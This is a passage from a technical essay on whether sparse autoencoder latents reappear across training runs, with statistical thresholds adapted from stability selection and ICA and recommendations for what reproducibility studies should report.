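The Pythia results confirm that 78,000 is too low. The 35 percent of latents with no counterpart in any of the eight other runs total about 103,000 across the nine runs (0.35 × 32,768 × 9), which already exceeds the estimate.

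These are counts of latents, and the network may have far fewer variables. If several runs describe the same plane with different axes, the calculation counts every axis. Still, a single dictionary doesn't list everything the method can find. Even a 99 percent share would leave about 330 of 32,768 latents unmatched, and perfect agreement would not rule out features that every run misses.

Suppose a researcher explains a behaviour with a circuit of ten latents, each with a 75 percent chance of reappearing in a new run. If the chances are independent, all ten reappear with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 percent. On average, 7.5 would reappear, so part of the explanation would usually survive.

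However, we can't infer much about a particular circuit from the average share. If all ten latents come from the stable group, where each reappears at least 95 percent of the time, the whole set reappears at least about 60 percent of the time. For the set to have a 90 percent chance, each latent needs a chance of about 99 percent. These figures depend on the latents reappearing independently. If the ten always appeared or disappeared together, a 75 percent chance for each would mean a 75 percent chance for the set.

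The matched latents must also do the same thing in the network. Screening for this by comparing what two latents add at their own layer, as Li does, takes little compute. On the first set of test images, this comparison wrongly predicted the result of the full removal test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs. But one pair repeatedly passed the screen and failed the full test, even on new images, so latents that support an important claim still need the full test.

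Suppose an engineer finds a latent that fires when a model writes insecure code, and uses it as an alarm. As long as the engineer keeps the same SAE, the dictionary's shared fraction is almost irrelevant, because the latent doesn't have to reappear in another SAE. The alarm's usefulness depends on how often it catches insecure code and how often it goes off by mistake, which the engineer can measure on labelled examples.

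Reappearance matters if the engineer has to retrain the SAE or claims that the latent is one of the model's own variables. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate of average consistency. That is reasonable for an average over thousands of latents, but judging a single latent takes far more runs. The table shows the lowest reappearance probability that is still plausible for a latent with a match in all the other runs. If the true probability were below this value, the latent would have a match in all of them less than 5 percent of the time.

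| Other runs, all with a match | Lowest plausible reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 95 | 97% |

Even these figures are too optimistic if the researcher picked the latent because of its perfect record. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 6,200 latents were neither stable nor unstable, and they reappeared in roughly 60 percent of runs. If each had exactly a 60 percent chance of reappearing in any run, about 2,200 would have matches in both of two other runs, and about 100 would have matches in all of eight. As with the dead salmon, some candidates will pass by luck when there are many. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing latents with one set of runs and testing them with another.

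**Exploratory search.** Low agreement can be an advantage here, because a latent that appears in only one run may draw attention to a real pattern, which the researcher can then check without the SAE. A second Pythia run supplies about 19,000 new latents with a 42 percent overlap, but would supply only about 3,300 with a 90 percent overlap. Low agreement also produces more false leads, so the later checks matter more than the shared fraction.

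### How statisticians set such thresholds

Other fields also repeat an analysis and keep the results that recur. Their methods suggest how researchers could justify a cutoff for SAEs.

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced stability selection in 2010 for problems such as finding which of thousands of genes help to predict a disease. The method repeatedly draws a random half of the data, selects variables from it, and keeps those selected in at least a fraction π of the draws. The threshold π must be above one half. It comes with a limit on mistakes:

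expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidate variables and q is the average number selected per draw. With 1,000 candidates and an average of 20 selected per draw, the average number of false selections is at most 2 at a threshold of 0.6 and at most 0.5 at a threshold of 0.9. A researcher can therefore decide how many false selections are acceptable and calculate the threshold from that. The guarantee assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected and that the selection method is no worse than guessing.

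The formula doesn't carry over directly to SAEs because a latent can point in any direction, so there is no fixed list of candidates. Stability selection also changes the data between runs, whereas most seed studies keep it the same, so a latent that reflects an oddity of one text sample could appear in every run. This is especially concerning for rare latents, which may depend on only a few documents.

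Independent component analysis (ICA) is a closer comparison. It looks for directions along which a dataset's signals are statistically independent, and neuroscientists use it to separate overlapping sources in brain recordings. Like SAEs, many ICA algorithms start from random values and can give different results from run to run. The Icasso tool runs the algorithm many times, from different starts and on resampled data, and groups similar components into clusters. It scores each cluster by the average similarity between its components minus their average similarity to components outside it.

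The Icasso score ranks components but doesn't by itself provide an error rate. Aapo Hyvärinen, one of its developers, later proposed tests that compare components from different people or recording sessions. These tests calculate how similar unrelated components would be by chance and set the cutoff to limit false positives. Song and colleagues based PW-MCC on a similarity measure from ICA and dictionary learning but didn't include such a test.

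SAE researchers could use networks with random weights for the same purpose. Suppose that 50 percent of latents pass a stability cutoff on a trained network and 5 percent pass it on a random one. If latents that require no learning are equally common in both networks, they make up about a tenth of the trained network's stable latents. A researcher could raise the cutoff until this proportion was acceptably low. The cutoff would then be based on an estimated error rate instead of a convention, although the estimate's accuracy would depend on how suitable the random network is as a comparison.

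### What a study should report

The most useful addition would be the probability that each latent reappears in another run, along with the number of runs used to estimate it. Readers could then look up the latents that a particular claim depends on, which they can't do with a dictionary-wide average. The study should also state whether the runs differed only in their seeds or also in their data.

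A summary figure should take into account how much each latent matters. If wᵢ is the effect of removing latent i, such as the increase in the model's prediction error, and p̂ᵢ is its estimated reappearance probability, then

weighted share = Σ wᵢp̂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Nobody has published a reappearance rate weighted by effect for the GPT-2 runs, but firing frequency can serve as a rough proxy for effect. Stable latents make up 52 percent of the dictionary and each fire on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, while unstable ones make up 10 percent and fire on 0.18 percent. The remaining latents must fire on about 0.38 percent for 64 latents to be active per token. Weighting by these frequencies raises the average reappearance rate from 75 to about 81 percent. Weighting by effect would probably raise it further, since removing unstable latents did little harm. The unweighted rate is still worth reporting,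 because an average weighted by total effect can hide a rare latent that matters greatly when it fires.

Every share also needs a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends a comparison with random dictionaries, along with reports of reconstruction, agreement between activations on new data, and tests against known features or practical tasks. A study should also train SAEs on a random-weight copy of the network. A 75 percent share would mean little if the same SAE design reached 60 percent on the random copy, but much more if it reached 5 percent.
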